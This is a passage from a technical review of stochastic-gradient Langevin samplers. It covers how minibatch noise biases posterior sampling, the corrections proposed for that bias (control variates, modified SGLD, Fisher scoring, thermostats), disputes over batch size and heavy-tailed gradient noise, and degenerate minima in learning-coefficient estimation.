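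At w₁ = 1.1, the correction reduces the noise from 5.1 to 0.046, a factor of about 110. At w₁ = 2, it reduces the noise from 10.6 to 3.1. At (−1, −1), which gives the same predictions as the reference, it raises the noise from 5 to 20. None of these factors depends on n, so more data would not improve them. The gain depends on how far the chain moves along the valley, and a stronger Gaussian factor would keep the chain closer to w*.

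If the network fits every example exactly at w*, all the reference gradients are zero, and so is the correction. Fixed-point SGLD then takes the same steps as SGLD but computes twice as many gradients. This is the case for the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues.

SVRG could move the reference to follow the chain along the valley. In the runs where Lau and colleagues make 50 passes through the data, refreshing the reference once per pass would triple the number of gradient evaluations. That could still be worthwhile if it allowed steps more than three times as long.

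### The dispute over batch size

Two papers that share two authors, Nagapetyan and Szpruch, disagree about whether minibatches save work without any correction. Both estimate a posterior average from the end points of many independent chains, and count the work as the number of chains times the steps per chain times the examples read per step.

Nagapetyan and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the total computation is roughly the same for every batch size, because smaller batches need proportionally smaller steps. For an error of order n^(−1/2), it is of order n log n with or without subsampling. Fixed-point SGLD reduces this to order log n, not counting the computation needed to find the mode.

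Majka and colleagues reject this conclusion in their 2026 paper as "an artifact of the method of analysis", which used bounds that were not sharp enough. In their new estimates, a full-gradient chain needs on the order of 1/τ steps per unit of time to reach a root-mean-square error of τ. (They rescale time so that the speed of the dynamics does not depend on n.) An SGLD chain needs whichever is larger of 1/τ and (n − b)/(nbτ²). After multiplying by the examples read per step, full gradients require less work only if

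n < 1/τ and b/n < 1 − τn.

For an error of 0.001, a dataset of 500 examples satisfies the first condition, and full gradients then take less computation than batches of fewer than 250 examples. For datasets of more than 1,000 examples, SGLD takes less computation than full gradients at every batch size. These thresholds ignore constant factors.

Majka and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior. The table gives the number of example evaluations they needed to estimate the average of sin w with a target error of 0.001.

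| n | Full gradients | SGLD, b = 20 | SGLD, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7×10⁷ | 2.4×10⁸ | – |
| 1,000 | 5.6×10⁷ | 3.6×10⁷ | 2.4×10⁷ |
| 100,000 | 9.0×10⁷ | 7.0×10⁵ | 7.3×10⁵ |
| 10,000,000 | 6.9×10⁹ | 4.0×10⁵ | 4.1×10⁵ |

The best-performing method changes near n = 1,000, as predicted. But in the two largest datasets, making the batch five times as large changes the computation SGLD needs by less than 5%, so the 2017 result holds well there.

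The large advantage over full gradients is less certain, because the full-gradient chains could have taken much longer steps. At n = 100,000, the posterior standard deviation in this test is about 0.0004. If each full-gradient step removes half the distance to the posterior mean, a chain that starts within 0.5 of the mean has an expected position within 0.0005 of it after ten steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.00044. One such chain meets the target after ten passes through the data, whereas the table's figure corresponds to 900. Ten passes require a million evaluations, not far above SGLD's 700,000, although better tuning might also reduce SGLD's figure.

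The published procedure for choosing the step size cannot find this solution because it starts from a step of 4τ in rescaled time and only halves it. It also compares the paths of two chains with different step sizes, which is a stricter test than comparing their averages. The theory is similarly strict, requiring steps proportional to τ even when the posterior is so narrow that longer steps would cause little bias.

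For the largest dataset, the error target is too loose for the comparison to be a good test of posterior sampling. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.00004, or 1/26 of the permitted error, so the posterior mode alone would be accurate enough. The table shows that minibatches are an efficient way to find the centre of a narrow posterior, but measuring its width requires a much smaller τ.

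Both papers also assume that the gradient of every example pulls the chain inwards at least in proportion to its distance, which excludes most models of interest. Even linear regression with two parameters violates this, because the loss on one example is flat in some direction. Baker and colleagues start from a similar assumption, but note that their argument holds as long as the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of U stays bounded as n grows.

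Both complexity analyses also assume that the averaged quantity is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Squared-error loss grows quadratically, so it isn't Lipschitz. Majka and colleagues tried w² in their experiments and saw a similar pattern. At n = 100,000 and b = 20, full gradients took 1.2×10⁸ evaluations and SGLD took 1.6×10⁶. They leave the theory for such functions open.

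Estimating a learning coefficient requires an accurate mean loss because the estimator multiplies it by nβ. At n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, an error of 1 in the coefficient corresponds to an error of about 0.0001 in the mean loss. If the rule of Majka and colleagues applied to the loss, full gradients could be better only for datasets smaller than about 8,700 examples, so the rule would favour minibatches here. The quadratic model also favours minibatches at this temperature, by a factor of about 11.

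## Can the injected noise be adjusted to allow for minibatch noise?

A sampler can leave the minibatch noise as it is and inject less noise of its own, so that the two together have the covariance εI that the posterior requires. The injected noise then needs the covariance

εI − (ε²/4)(nβ)²Σ(w)/b.

In the quadratic model, this removes the minibatch part of the bias and leaves only the discretisation error. But the adjustment is not always possible. Along an eigenvector of Σ(w), the expression equals ε(1 − r), where r is plain SGLD's ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise variance. If r exceeds 1, the minibatch noise alone is already too strong in that direction, and the injected noise would need a negative variance. The direction with the strongest noise therefore limits the step size to

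ε ≤ 4b/((nβ)²λ_max(Σ)).

In the running example, with n = 100,000, b = 512 and a well-specified quadratic model, each gradient step can then remove at most 11.8% of the distance to the minimum when β = 1/log n, and at most 1.02% when β = 1. These limits would be generous if Σ were known exactly. If the sampled variance is allowed to be 5% too large, the adjusted sampler needs about 5,000 gradient evaluations to decorrelate at β = 1/log n, half as many as fixed-point SGLD. At β = 1, it needs about 50,000, a twentieth as many as plain SGLD.

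The same subtraction removes too much when batches are reshuffled, because their noise partly cancels. In the reshuffling example at x = 0.01, the sampled variance would go from about 4% too large to about 4% too small.

### Modified SGLD

The modified SGLD of Vollmer and colleagues multiplies the usual injected noise by a matrix:

√ε (I − R/2)η, with R = ε(nβ)²Σ(w)/(4b).

R contains the noise ratios, and r is its eigenvalue in a given direction. The injected covariance is now ε(I − R + R²/4), which is the required covariance plus a small remainder. It is a square, so it can't become negative, and the method runs at any noise ratio. The excess noise falls from r to r²/4. That is an improvement only while r is below 4, and at higher ratios the modification makes the bias worse. (The formula in the paper's introduction uses the covariance of the whole gradient estimate where the derivation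 uses half the gradient, so it subtracts four times too much.)

In Vollmer and colleagues' Gaussian example at x = 0.05, batches of 200 give r = 0.1, and the modification reduces the excess variance from 13% to 2.8%, almost the full-gradient figure. Batches of 10 give r of about 2.5, and the sampled variance falls only from 3.6 to 2.6 times the correct variance. They conclude that, for a fixed x, the batch must be a fixed fraction of the data for the modification to help. When they searched for the settings that need the least computation, the modified version's best batch size levelled off as the accuracy target tightened, whereas SGLD's kept growing. The modified version also kept a roughly constant advantage over full gradients.

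Σ(w) is unknown outside special cases, so Vollmer and colleagues suggest estimating it from the current batch. An unbiased estimate preserves the first-order correction. The sampler doesn't need to form a d × d matrix, because it only multiplies the estimated covariance by the random vector η, which takes b dot products with the single-example gradients. However, it needs those gradients separately, whereas ordinary training code computes only their sum.

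The estimated matrix also has errors, which matter more in high dimensions. If the gradients are roughly Gaussian, squaring the matrix adds about r·tr(R)/(4(b − 1)) to the excess noise. The modification therefore adds more excess noise than it removes once the noise ratios, summed over all directions, exceed about 4b. With b = 512 and a million parameters, this threshold corresponds to an average ratio of only 0.002.

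With small batches, the modified version can be less accurate than SGLD even when there are only three parameters. Vollmer and colleagues ran a logistic regression with 1,000 data points and a step size of 0.002, averaging over 100 runs. With batches of 150, the modified version estimated the posterior mean more accurately than SGLD, but with batches of 50 it was less accurate. With batches of 10, its mean squared error never fell below 1.

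### Fisher scoring

Instead of fitting the noise to the drift, a sampler can fit the drift to the noise. A diffusion with drift −½G∇U and noise covariance G has the same stationary distribution for every constant positive definite matrix G. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which Ahn, Korattikara and Welling introduced in *Bayesian Posterior Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Fisher Scoring* (2012), multiplies the gradient by such a matrix and adds noise. If the injected noise has covariance Q, the two parts match when

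G = Q + (nβ)²GΣG/(4b).

With Q = 0, the minibatch noise is the only noise, and G is 4b/(nβ)² times the inverse of Σ. In a well-specified model, each step then reduces the distance to the minimum by the same fraction, 2b/(nβ), in every direction. This avoids the slow mixing along flat directions that limits SGLD.

Mandt and colleagues prove that the stationary distribution is exactly the posterior under the assumptions they used for SGD, if the noise covariance is known. Vollmer and colleagues contrast this global fit to a Gaussian posterior with their own correction, which uses the noise at the current w. If G changes with w, the drift needs another term containing the derivatives of G.

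The full method has to store and invert a d × d matrix. For 100 million parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁶ entries, or 40 petabytes in single precision. In the image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the rank of Σ was at most 2% of the number of parameters, so Σ could not be inverted and some injected noise would be essential. Mandt and colleagues also give diagonal and scalar versions.

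### Thermostats

A thermostat avoids estimating Σ and reacts to the effect of the noise. It works with a momentum vector q, whose components should have mean square 1 at the correct temperature. Minibatch noise heats the system by making the momenta too large, and friction cools it. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, let the friction ζ vary:

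dw = q dt,
dq = −(minibatch estimate of ∇U) dt − ζq dt + √(2A₀) dB,
dζ = (‖q‖²/d − 1) dt,

where A₀ sets the strength of the injected noise. When the momenta are too large, ζ rises until the extra friction removes the extra heat. The only additional cost is one number and one dot product per step.

In a one-dimensional test with two wells, Ding and colleagues added gradient noise of known strength, for which the correct friction was 1. With the friction fixed at 10, the sampler got stuck in one well, and with 0.1 it wandered almost at random. With the thermostat, the friction settled at 1 by itself, and the sampler reproduced the target density over a million samples. This confirms the mechanism, but only for constant noise in one dimension.

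The proof by Ding and colleagues requires noise of constant strength. They justify this assumption because the posterior is narrow in large datasets, but using a single friction variable also requires the noise to be equally strong in every direction. *Relativistic Monte Carlo* (2016) objects that real minibatch noise is generally neither constant nor equal in all directions, though it reports numerical evidence that thermostats improve stability and mixing. A friction matrix would handle unequal noise, but it takes d² extra variables, which Ding and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

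*Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification* (2019) points out two further drawbacks of thermostats. Stronger minibatch noise increases the friction, which slows convergence, and the friction can become negative, which amplifies the momentum. The paper's variant first compensates for minibatch noise by injecting less noise, and it keeps the friction above a fixed minimum. It therefore combines a thermostat with the subtraction above.

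The covariance-controlled thermostat, introduced in *Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling* (2015), adds an explicit estimate of Σ(w) to handle noise that varies with position. *Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat* (2025) removes the moving average from the estimate and replaces the full matrix with a matrix exponential applied to a vector. It reports larger usable step sizes and lower test errors, but test error measures prediction rather than sampling accuracy.

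### What diagonal and scalar approximations lose

Suppose the noise driving the momentum has strength 3 in one direction and 1 in another. A single friction variable settles at the average, 2. In a quadratic model, the sampled variance is 1.5 times the correct value in the first direction and 0.5 times in the second. Injecting noise of strength 10 in both directions reduces the errors to about 8%, but raises the friction from 2 to 12.

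A diagonal correction gives each parameter the right amount of noise but ignores correlations between parameters. If two parameters both have noise ratio r and their gradients have correlation ρ, correcting only for the variances leaves the total noise too strong by a fraction rρ along one diagonal of the plane and too weak by the same fraction along the other. When many parameters share correlated noise, these errors can add up along a single direction.

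The average loss is less affected than the individual variances. For small steps in a quadratic model, the posterior average of U above its minimum depends only on the total noise variance, summed over all directions. A diagonal or scalar correction with the right total therefore gives the correct average even if the noise covariance has the wrong shape. In the thermostat example, the factors 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. But U also includes the Gaussian factor that keeps a learning-coefficient sampler near w*. If some directions are flat, errors in the individual variances can shift part of the average from that factor to the loss, or vice versa.

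Changes in Σ(w) along the path are harder to correct for, because even a perfect estimate becomes inaccurate as w moves. In the two-layer linear example, the total gradient variance more than doubles along the valley from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), so a correction measured at the first point would remove less than half the noise at the second. In the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, Σ is zero at w*, so a correction measured there would remove none of the noise elsewhere.

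### Controlled noise in feedforward networks

Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, subtract a diagonal estimate and keep the minibatch noise so weak that the neglected parts should hardly matter. Their sampler has momentum and gives each parameter an artificial mass. A heavier parameter moves less in response to a noisy gradient. They set the masses so that every parameter has the same ratio of minibatch noise to required noise, typically a few per cent.

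The subtraction becomes impossible when this ratio exceeds about one half, not one. Each minibatch gradient updates the momentum twice, at the end of one step and the start of the next, so its errors add up instead of averaging out.

To estimate the variances, the sampler draws many batches at the current position, then holds the estimates fixed for a while. In the timing tests it drew 100 batches, which amounts to a full pass through the data when each batch holds 1% of it. For the largest network at the shortest sampling interval, estimating the variances took about as long as sampling (0.051 seconds against 0.052).

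Zambon and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 11,160, 101,610 and 1,006,110 parameters and five training examples per parameter. The task was to classify random binary vectors into ten classes. Their target distribution is proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is a mean loss with a weight penalty, so 1/T corresponds to nβ. At their main setting, T = 10⁻⁶, nβ is about three times the value that learning-coefficient estimates would use for the largest network.

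For the smallest network, they compared the sampler with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses full gradients and an accept-or-reject test. The mean loss, the squared size of the weights and the training error agreed to within about 2%, with somewhat larger differences in the loss at low temperatures. They checked the noise at a noise ratio of 3%, where omitting the subtraction would make the total noise variance about 6% too large. If the comparison used a similar ratio, much of the agreement comes from keeping the noise small, and the test gives little evidence of how well the subtraction would work at ratios near the limit.

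Hybrid Monte Carlo explored the two smaller networks faster in wall-clock time, because the hardware could compute full gradients in parallel. At a million parameters, the controlled sampler was much faster. A single hybrid Monte Carlo move took 3,200 seconds, and the chain hardly left its starting point, so it gives only a weak check of accuracy at the size where the new method is most useful. The controlled sampler also explored the largest network faster than a version that used small steps without adjusting the masses.

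### Can minibatch noise replace the injected noise?

Microcanonical Langevin dynamics moves through parameter space at constant speed and uses noise only to change direction. In continuous time, it has the correct stationary distribution at any noise strength, without friction, provided the noise is equally strong in all directions. Minibatch noise might therefore replace the injected noise if it met this condition. Ordinary minibatch noise does not, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that unequal noise creates an extra drift in the direction of motion, so the posterior is no longer stationary.

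Sommer and colleagues rescale each parameter by a moving estimate of its gradient noise, to make the noise more nearly equal across parameters. The method stores only two numbers per parameter. Like Fisher scoring with a varying matrix, it needs a derivative term to be exact, but they leave this term out because of the computation it requires.

They tested the samplers on three ten-dimensional targets with artificial Gaussian noise that was on average larger than the gradient. For each method, they ran ten chains of a million steps and tuned the step size to minimize the bias. The table gives the results for a Gaussian with very unequal variances. The bias is the squared error in the second moment, divided by the variance of the squared parameter and averaged over the dimensions.

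| Noise | SGLD | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Unequal along the axes | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Unequal and correlated | 0.189 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Correlated, varying with position | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

Rescaling helps even where the noise is correlated, although a diagonal method cannot remove correlations. The remaining bias is large. For a Gaussian, a bias of 0.055 corresponds to a typical error of about a third in the variance. The full-gradient version has a bias of only 0.0001. On a banana-shaped target with correlated noise, the rescaled method scored 0.070 and SGLD 0.074, a difference within the sampling error. The comparison did not include modified SGLD or a thermostat.

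Sommer and colleagues then moved to neural networks, where they measured predictions. On three regression problems with about 700 parameters, and with the same number of passes through the data, the rescaled method came close to its full-gradient counterpart. They say it closed the gap entirely, but on one dataset its log predictive density was 2.02, compared with 2.20 for the full-gradient method, a difference well outside the variation between data splits.

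The fixed-step versions diverged with 428,000 parameters. The final algorithm adapts the step size and rejects any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. Unlike a Metropolis–Hastings test, this rule does not preserve the posterior. On an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, the final algorithm had a log predictive density of −0.260, almost the same as the −0.258 of SGLD with a cyclical step size. Sommer and colleagues warn that good predictive scores in neural networks do not imply an accurate posterior, and acknowledge that the diagonal approximation leaves some bias.

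## Does it matter that minibatch noise is not Gaussian?

Modified SGLD, Fisher scoring and thermostats all correct for the covariance of the minibatch noise. The covariance describes zero-mean noise completely only if the noise is Gaussian, and minibatch noise often isn't. When the step size ε is small, non-Gaussian noise makes little difference to SGLD, because skewness and heavy tails affect the bias at higher orders of ε than the covariance. But when the steps are large, the chain itself can develop heavy tails, even if the noise at every fixed w has moments of all orders.

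People use "heavy-tailed noise" to mean three different things. If we hold w fixed and draw many batches, the gradients may have a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution. If we move w, the size of the noise may change, even when the noise is exactly Gaussian at every w. If we run the chain for a long time, its iterates may have heavy tails, with rare but enormous excursions. Gradients with infinite variance would give the iterates infinite variance too, but the iterates can also have infinite variance when the gradients have finite variance at every w.

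Noise can bias SGLD substantially even when it is Gaussian. In Sommer and colleagues' experiments with artificial Gaussian noise, SGLD's bias on the banana-shaped target was 0.079 when the noise varied with position and 0.005 when it was equal in all directions.

### Why the covariance matters most

Take one parameter, and let ζ = nβξ be the error that a minibatch makes in the gradient of U. The minibatch moves the chain by an extra −(ε/2)ζ. Let v be the point that the chain would otherwise have reached, and let g be a smooth test function. Averaging a Taylor expansion over the possible batches gives

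E[g(v − (ε/2)ζ)] = g(v) + (ε²/8)E[ζ²]g″(v) − (ε³/48)E[ζ³]g‴(v) + (ε⁴/384)E[ζ⁴]g⁗(v) − …

The term in g′ is missing because ζ has mean zero. Adding up the effects of many steps lowers their order in ε by one, as in the first-order expansion for fixed step sizes, so the noise variance contributes to the stationary bias at order ε. The third moment first contributes at order ε² and the fourth at order ε³.

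Larger batches also make the noise closer to Gaussian. For b independent draws, the variance of the mean falls as 1/b, its third central moment falls as 1/b², and the difference between its fourth central moment and that of a Gaussian with the same variance falls as 1/b³.

The quadratic model shows how small the effect can be. If all examples have the same curvature a, and their gradients have third central moment κ₃, the third central moment of the stationary distribution is

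−x³κ₃ / (a³b²[1 − (1 − x)³]),

where x is again the fraction of the distance to the minimum that one gradient step removes. In the running example (n = 100,000, b = 512, β = 1/log n) at x = 0.01, single-example gradients with a skewness of 10 give the chain a skewness of only 0.0009. (An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2.) The minibatch noise meanwhile adds 8.5% to the variance, whatever its shape.

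A finite dataset also limits how extreme the noise can be. At fixed w, a batch gradient can take only finitely many values, so all its moments are finite, as Zambon and colleagues point out for the variance. The skewness of n equally likely values is largest, at about √n (316 here), when all but one are equal. Even then, the chain's skewness would be only about 0.03.

With a batch size of one, a single-example skewness of 10 would give the chain a skewness of 0.9. But the chain's variance would also be 45 times too large, which would be a bigger problem than the skewness.

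The expansion fails when a single noisy step can move the chain far enough for g to change substantially. In Paulin and Whalley's example, the target has width 1, and a gradient error of ±σ/√p, which occurs with probability p, moves the chain by εσ/(2√p). The expansion is therefore useful only if p is well above ε²σ²/4. For smaller p, the fourth-moment term, which is proportional to 1/p, is no longer a small correction. The expansion also fails if the chain's moments are infinite, because the average of a fast-growing function may then not exist.

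### The dispute over tail indices

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) includes an early check of the Gaussian assumption, using the gradient of one randomly chosen weight in the output layer of an image classifier. The distribution of this gradient over single examples had two peaks. When the gradient was averaged over batches of 30 images, the distribution had one peak and a slight skew, which the paper presents as support for the Gaussian approximation at ordinary batch sizes.

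Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, disagreed and proposed that the noise follows an α-stable distribution. The tail index α is 2 for a Gaussian, and any smaller value implies infinite variance. For image classifiers trained on the CIFAR datasets, they estimated indices between about 1.0 and 1.2 in networks large enough to perform well, and larger batches barely changed the estimates. They were trying to explain why SGD seems to end up in wide minima, and α-stable noise would help explain this because it lets the parameters jump out of a narrow minimum, however deep it is.

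An index that low would be a serious problem for SGLD. Over a unit of simulated time, α-stable minibatch noise adds up to order ε^(1−1/α). For α = 2 this is √ε, which shrinks by a factor of 1,000 when ε falls by a factor of a million. For α = 1.1, it would shrink by a factor of only 3.5.

The estimates depend on a method that can mistake Gaussian noise for heavy-tailed noise. The sum of k independent α-stable values is typically k^(1/α) times as large as a single value. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore estimated α by putting the noise of all parameters and batches into one long list, cutting it into blocks, and comparing the typical size of a block's sum with that of a single entry. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) objected in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* that the estimator has no guarantee when the values are not α-stable, and that it treats the noise in different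 parameters as independent and identically distributed.

Unequal variances alone can produce the reported numbers. Suppose all the noise is Gaussian and independent, but 1% of the parameters have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have 0.001. The high-variance parameters dominate each block's sum, although a typical single entry comes from the rest. With a million parameters and 100 batches, each block contains 10,000 entries. If the high-variance parameters are spread evenly across blocks, the estimator gives an index of about 1.01 instead of the Gaussian value of 2. Doubling the batch size shrinks every entry by the same factor, so the estimate hardly changes.

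Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether minibatch noise is Gaussian. Every 100 training steps, they drew 1,000 minibatches, projected their noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard tests. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, the noise appeared Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. They argue that the noise at 32 is unlikely to be α-stable, because averaging over larger batches would then have left it α-stable. However, a random projection adds up the noise of many parameters, which can itself make the result look more Gaussian. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concluded that minibatch noise is in general neither Gaussian nor α-stable.

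Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, explained much of the disagreement by separating variation between parameters from variation between batches. They froze a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters and computed 5,000 gradients with batches of 100. In 82% of the gradients, the values across parameters were consistent with a power law. No parameter's values across batches were consistent with a power law, and 67% of the parameters passed a test for Gaussian noise. After training, 57% passed. The power laws across parameters arise because the parameters have very unequal variances, and they don't imply that any one parameter has heavy-tailed noise.

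Xie et al. say that Panigrahi et al. also tested the wrong quantity, but Panigrahi et al. describe a procedure that does compare batches at fixed parameters. Gaussian noise would pass Xie et al.'s test for about 95% of the parameters, and Xie et al. acknowledge that their pass rates stay well below this even with batches of 1,000.

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) found large differences between layers. The table gives the percentage of weights in AlexNet, another image classifier, whose noise passed as Gaussian across 200 batches. The last row weights the layers by size.

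| Layer | Weights | b = 64 | b = 512 | b = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,232 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 307,200 | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| 3 | 663,552 | 31% | 67% | 79% |
| 4 | 884,736 | 5% | 48% | 74% |
| 5 | 589,824 | 23% | 52% | 67% |
| All five | 2,468,544 | 24% | 58% | 74% |

At a batch size typical of learning-coefficient runs, the noise is therefore detectably non-Gaussian in roughly four out of ten weights. That alone does not imply much bias, because a test can detect skewness far too small to affect a sampler.

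The evidence from 2026 is still mixed. Zambon and colleagues tested the noise during sampling, in their smallest network with batches of 558 examples. The noise passed as Gaussian in 94.6% of the tests, about the rate expected for Gaussian noise. But each test used only 250 batches, too few to reveal rare batches with extreme noise, and the data were synthetic. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reported heavy-tailed noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. It estimated the tail index with the 2019 method, so the same objections apply. It also found that the noise grows in proportion to the gradient, which is evidence that the noise depends on the parameters.

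Optimisation theorists still cite the 2019 result. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) uses it as motivation, but distinguishes gradient noise from the sizes of the gradients themselves, which are roughly lognormal. *Muon Converges under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) calls the usual assumption of bounded variance unrealistic. On a finite training set the variance is finite at every w, but it can grow without limit as w moves away from the minimum, so there may be no single bound for all w. This growth can make the iterates heavy-tailed.

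### How multiplication produces heavy tails

Suppose a quantity doubles with probability 1/8 at each step and otherwise shrinks. The probability of k doublings in a row is 8^(−k), and they multiply the quantity by 2^k, so the chance of growing by a factor of t in this way falls only as t^(−3). This is a power law because the probability of a run of doublings falls exponentially with its length, while the growth it produces rises exponentially.

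Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, applied this idea to SGD. For linear regression, each step has the form w′ = Aw + B, where both A and B depend on the batch. In one dimension, the chain has light tails if B does and |A| never exceeds 1. If |A| sometimes exceeds 1 but the chain still contracts on average (E log|A| < 0), the stationary distribution has a power-law tail under mild conditions. Its exponent α solves

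E|A|^α = 1,

and the moments of order α and above are infinite. This exponent is not an α-stable index and can be much larger than 2. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, analysed the same least-squares problem in detail at almost the same time.

Consider a regression with one weight and batches of one example. The input z is a standard normal number, the output is w₀z + e with e a standard normal error, and u = w − w₀ is the distance from the minimum. The loss is half the squared error, so its average curvature is 1 and x = εnβ/2. With a flat prior, one SGLD step is

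u′ = (1 − xz²)u + xze + √ε η.

The gradient z²u − ze has finite moments of every order at each fixed u, and its variance is 2u² + 1. The chain contracts for ordinary inputs, but an input with z² above 2/x makes it overshoot and land further from the minimum than it started. For normal inputs,

E(1 − xz²)² = 1 − 2x + 3x²,
E(1 − xz²)⁴ = 1 − 4x + 18x² − 60x³ + 105x⁴.

The second moment of u is finite when the first expression is below 1, which requires x < 2/3. The fourth moment is finite when the second expression is below 1, which requires x to be below about 0.383. The average loss depends on u² and the variance of the loss depends on u⁴, so when x is between about 0.383 and 2/3, the loss has a finite average but infinite variance.

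Hodgkinson and Mahoney simulated this regression at x = 1/2, without the injected noise. The theory gives an exponent of about 2.90, and they estimated 2.95 ± 0.06 from ten million steps. Even with this much data, a statistical test could not rule out a lognormal tail, so a power law is very hard to establish from samples alone. With an exponent of 2.90, the error in the average loss falls only as about K^(−0.31) after K steps, so halving it takes a run more than nine times as long, instead of the usual four.

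The injected noise is additive and has light tails, so it does not change the exponent, and SGLD has the same power law as SGD at the same x. The posterior in this regression is Gaussian, so for a sampler the heavy tails are an error. Hodgkinson and Mahoney, however, regard heavy tails as useful for exploring many minima, and they say that their principles carry over to stochastic-gradient samplers.

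Averaging over a batch makes large factors rarer. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the limits on x are:

| Batch size | Second moment finite for x below | Fourth moment finite for x below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 512 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

With exact gradients, both limits would be 2. These heavy tails do not matter in this model at the step sizes needed for accurate sampling. For small x and b = 1, the tail exponent is roughly 1.8/x, so at x = 0.01 about the first 180 moments are finite.

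On a finite dataset, the power law can disappear. Among 100,000 normal inputs, the largest value of z² is typically about 20. If x is below about 0.1, no example can make the factor exceed 1 in absolute value, and the tails are light even with batches of one. Above that threshold, the tails are heavy again, although every gradient still has finite variance at fixed w.

Neural networks have no single curvature, so these thresholds do not transfer directly. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives equations for the mean and covariance of many SGD runs from the same starting point. The equations leave out the third and higher moments, so where they fail shows when those moments matter. In a linear network with eight weights, the equations overestimated the peak covariance, and the error grew with the third moment of the weights as the batches got smaller. In a network that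 distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value at low and medium noise.

At the smallest batch sizes, the second network's losses became heavy-tailed across runs and its predictions got worse. Schmid and Murray attribute these tails to multiplication by random batch Hessians, the mechanism in the regression example, but their experiment did not isolate the cause. They also estimated the tails from 256 runs over the first 50 steps, which is little data for measuring a tail.

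### Which results need more than the covariance?

If the expansion is valid, the first-order bias formula depends on the noise only through its covariance at each w. In the quadratic model with constant noise, the formula for the stationary variance is exact for any noise with the right variance, so the average loss does not depend on the shape of the noise. Modified SGLD with a known covariance therefore corrects the average loss just as well when the noise is skewed. The comparison of SGLD with SGD by Brosse and colleagues does not require Gaussian noise either, because both chains use the same minibatches.

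Consistency with shrinking steps also holds when the noise is not Gaussian, although the theorems of Teh and colleagues require moment bounds stronger than finite variance. A finite dataset satisfies these bounds if each example's gradient grows at most linearly. In the regression example, shrinking steps eventually bring x below any threshold, so a heavy tail at the start of the run does not persist.

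The fourth moment in Paulin and Whalley's W₂ bound is always finite on a finite dataset, but it can be too large for the bound to be useful. If one data point accounts for all the variation in the gradients, their bound for the quadratic example at x = 0.01 rises from 27% to 70% of the posterior standard deviation, although the chain's variance stays the same.

Error bars for an average loss require the iterates to have finite fourth moments, at least when the loss grows quadratically. If these moments are infinite, so is the variance of the loss, and the usual standard error has no finite value to estimate. The Monte Carlo term in the earlier formula for choosing the step size of a K-step run also depends on the fourth moment of w, which is why that formula assumed Gaussian minibatch noise.

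## What changes at a degenerate minimum?

At a degenerate minimum, the loss is flat in some directions. If the model is well specified, the minibatch noise also vanishes along those directions at the minimum, so the noise distorts the loss average less than at a regular minimum with the same step size. But the standard convergence theorems don't cover the usual examples of degenerate minima. Where the minima form a valley, minibatch noise pushes the chain along the valley towards its flattest part.

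### Which assumptions fail

Hitchcock and Hoogland examined the assumptions for deep linear networks. A network with M layers multiplies its input by the product of M weight matrices. Each entry of that product is a polynomial of degree M in the weights, so the squared error has degree 2M. The leading terms could cancel only for special inputs, which have probability zero if the input distribution has a density.

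The gradient of such a loss grows like the (2M − 1)th power of the distance from the origin. The consistency theorem for shrinking steps allows at most linear growth, and many other results assume a globally Lipschitz gradient, which implies the same limit. Both conditions fail for every network with two or more layers. The Gaussian factor around w* doesn't change this, since it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

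The W₂ bounds for fixed step sizes fail for another reason. They require positive curvature everywhere. A network with two weights whose product should be 1 violates this requirement, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both minima but the loss is higher at their midpoint.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a theorem that full-gradient Langevin sampling diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. In that theorem, it is the expected values that diverge, and a few extremely rare exploding paths can cause this even if a typical chain does not explode.

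The conditions fail because of how the loss grows far from the minimum, where a chain held near w* may never go. These failures have been attributed to degeneracy, which does accompany them in deep linear networks, since only a single layer has a gradient that grows linearly and only a single layer has no degenerate minima. But the loss w² + w⁴ breaks the conditions even though its minimum is regular. The loss w⁴/(1 + w²) has a degenerate minimum and still satisfies them, because it behaves like w⁴ near zero and like w² far away.

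### Can the chain stay near w*?

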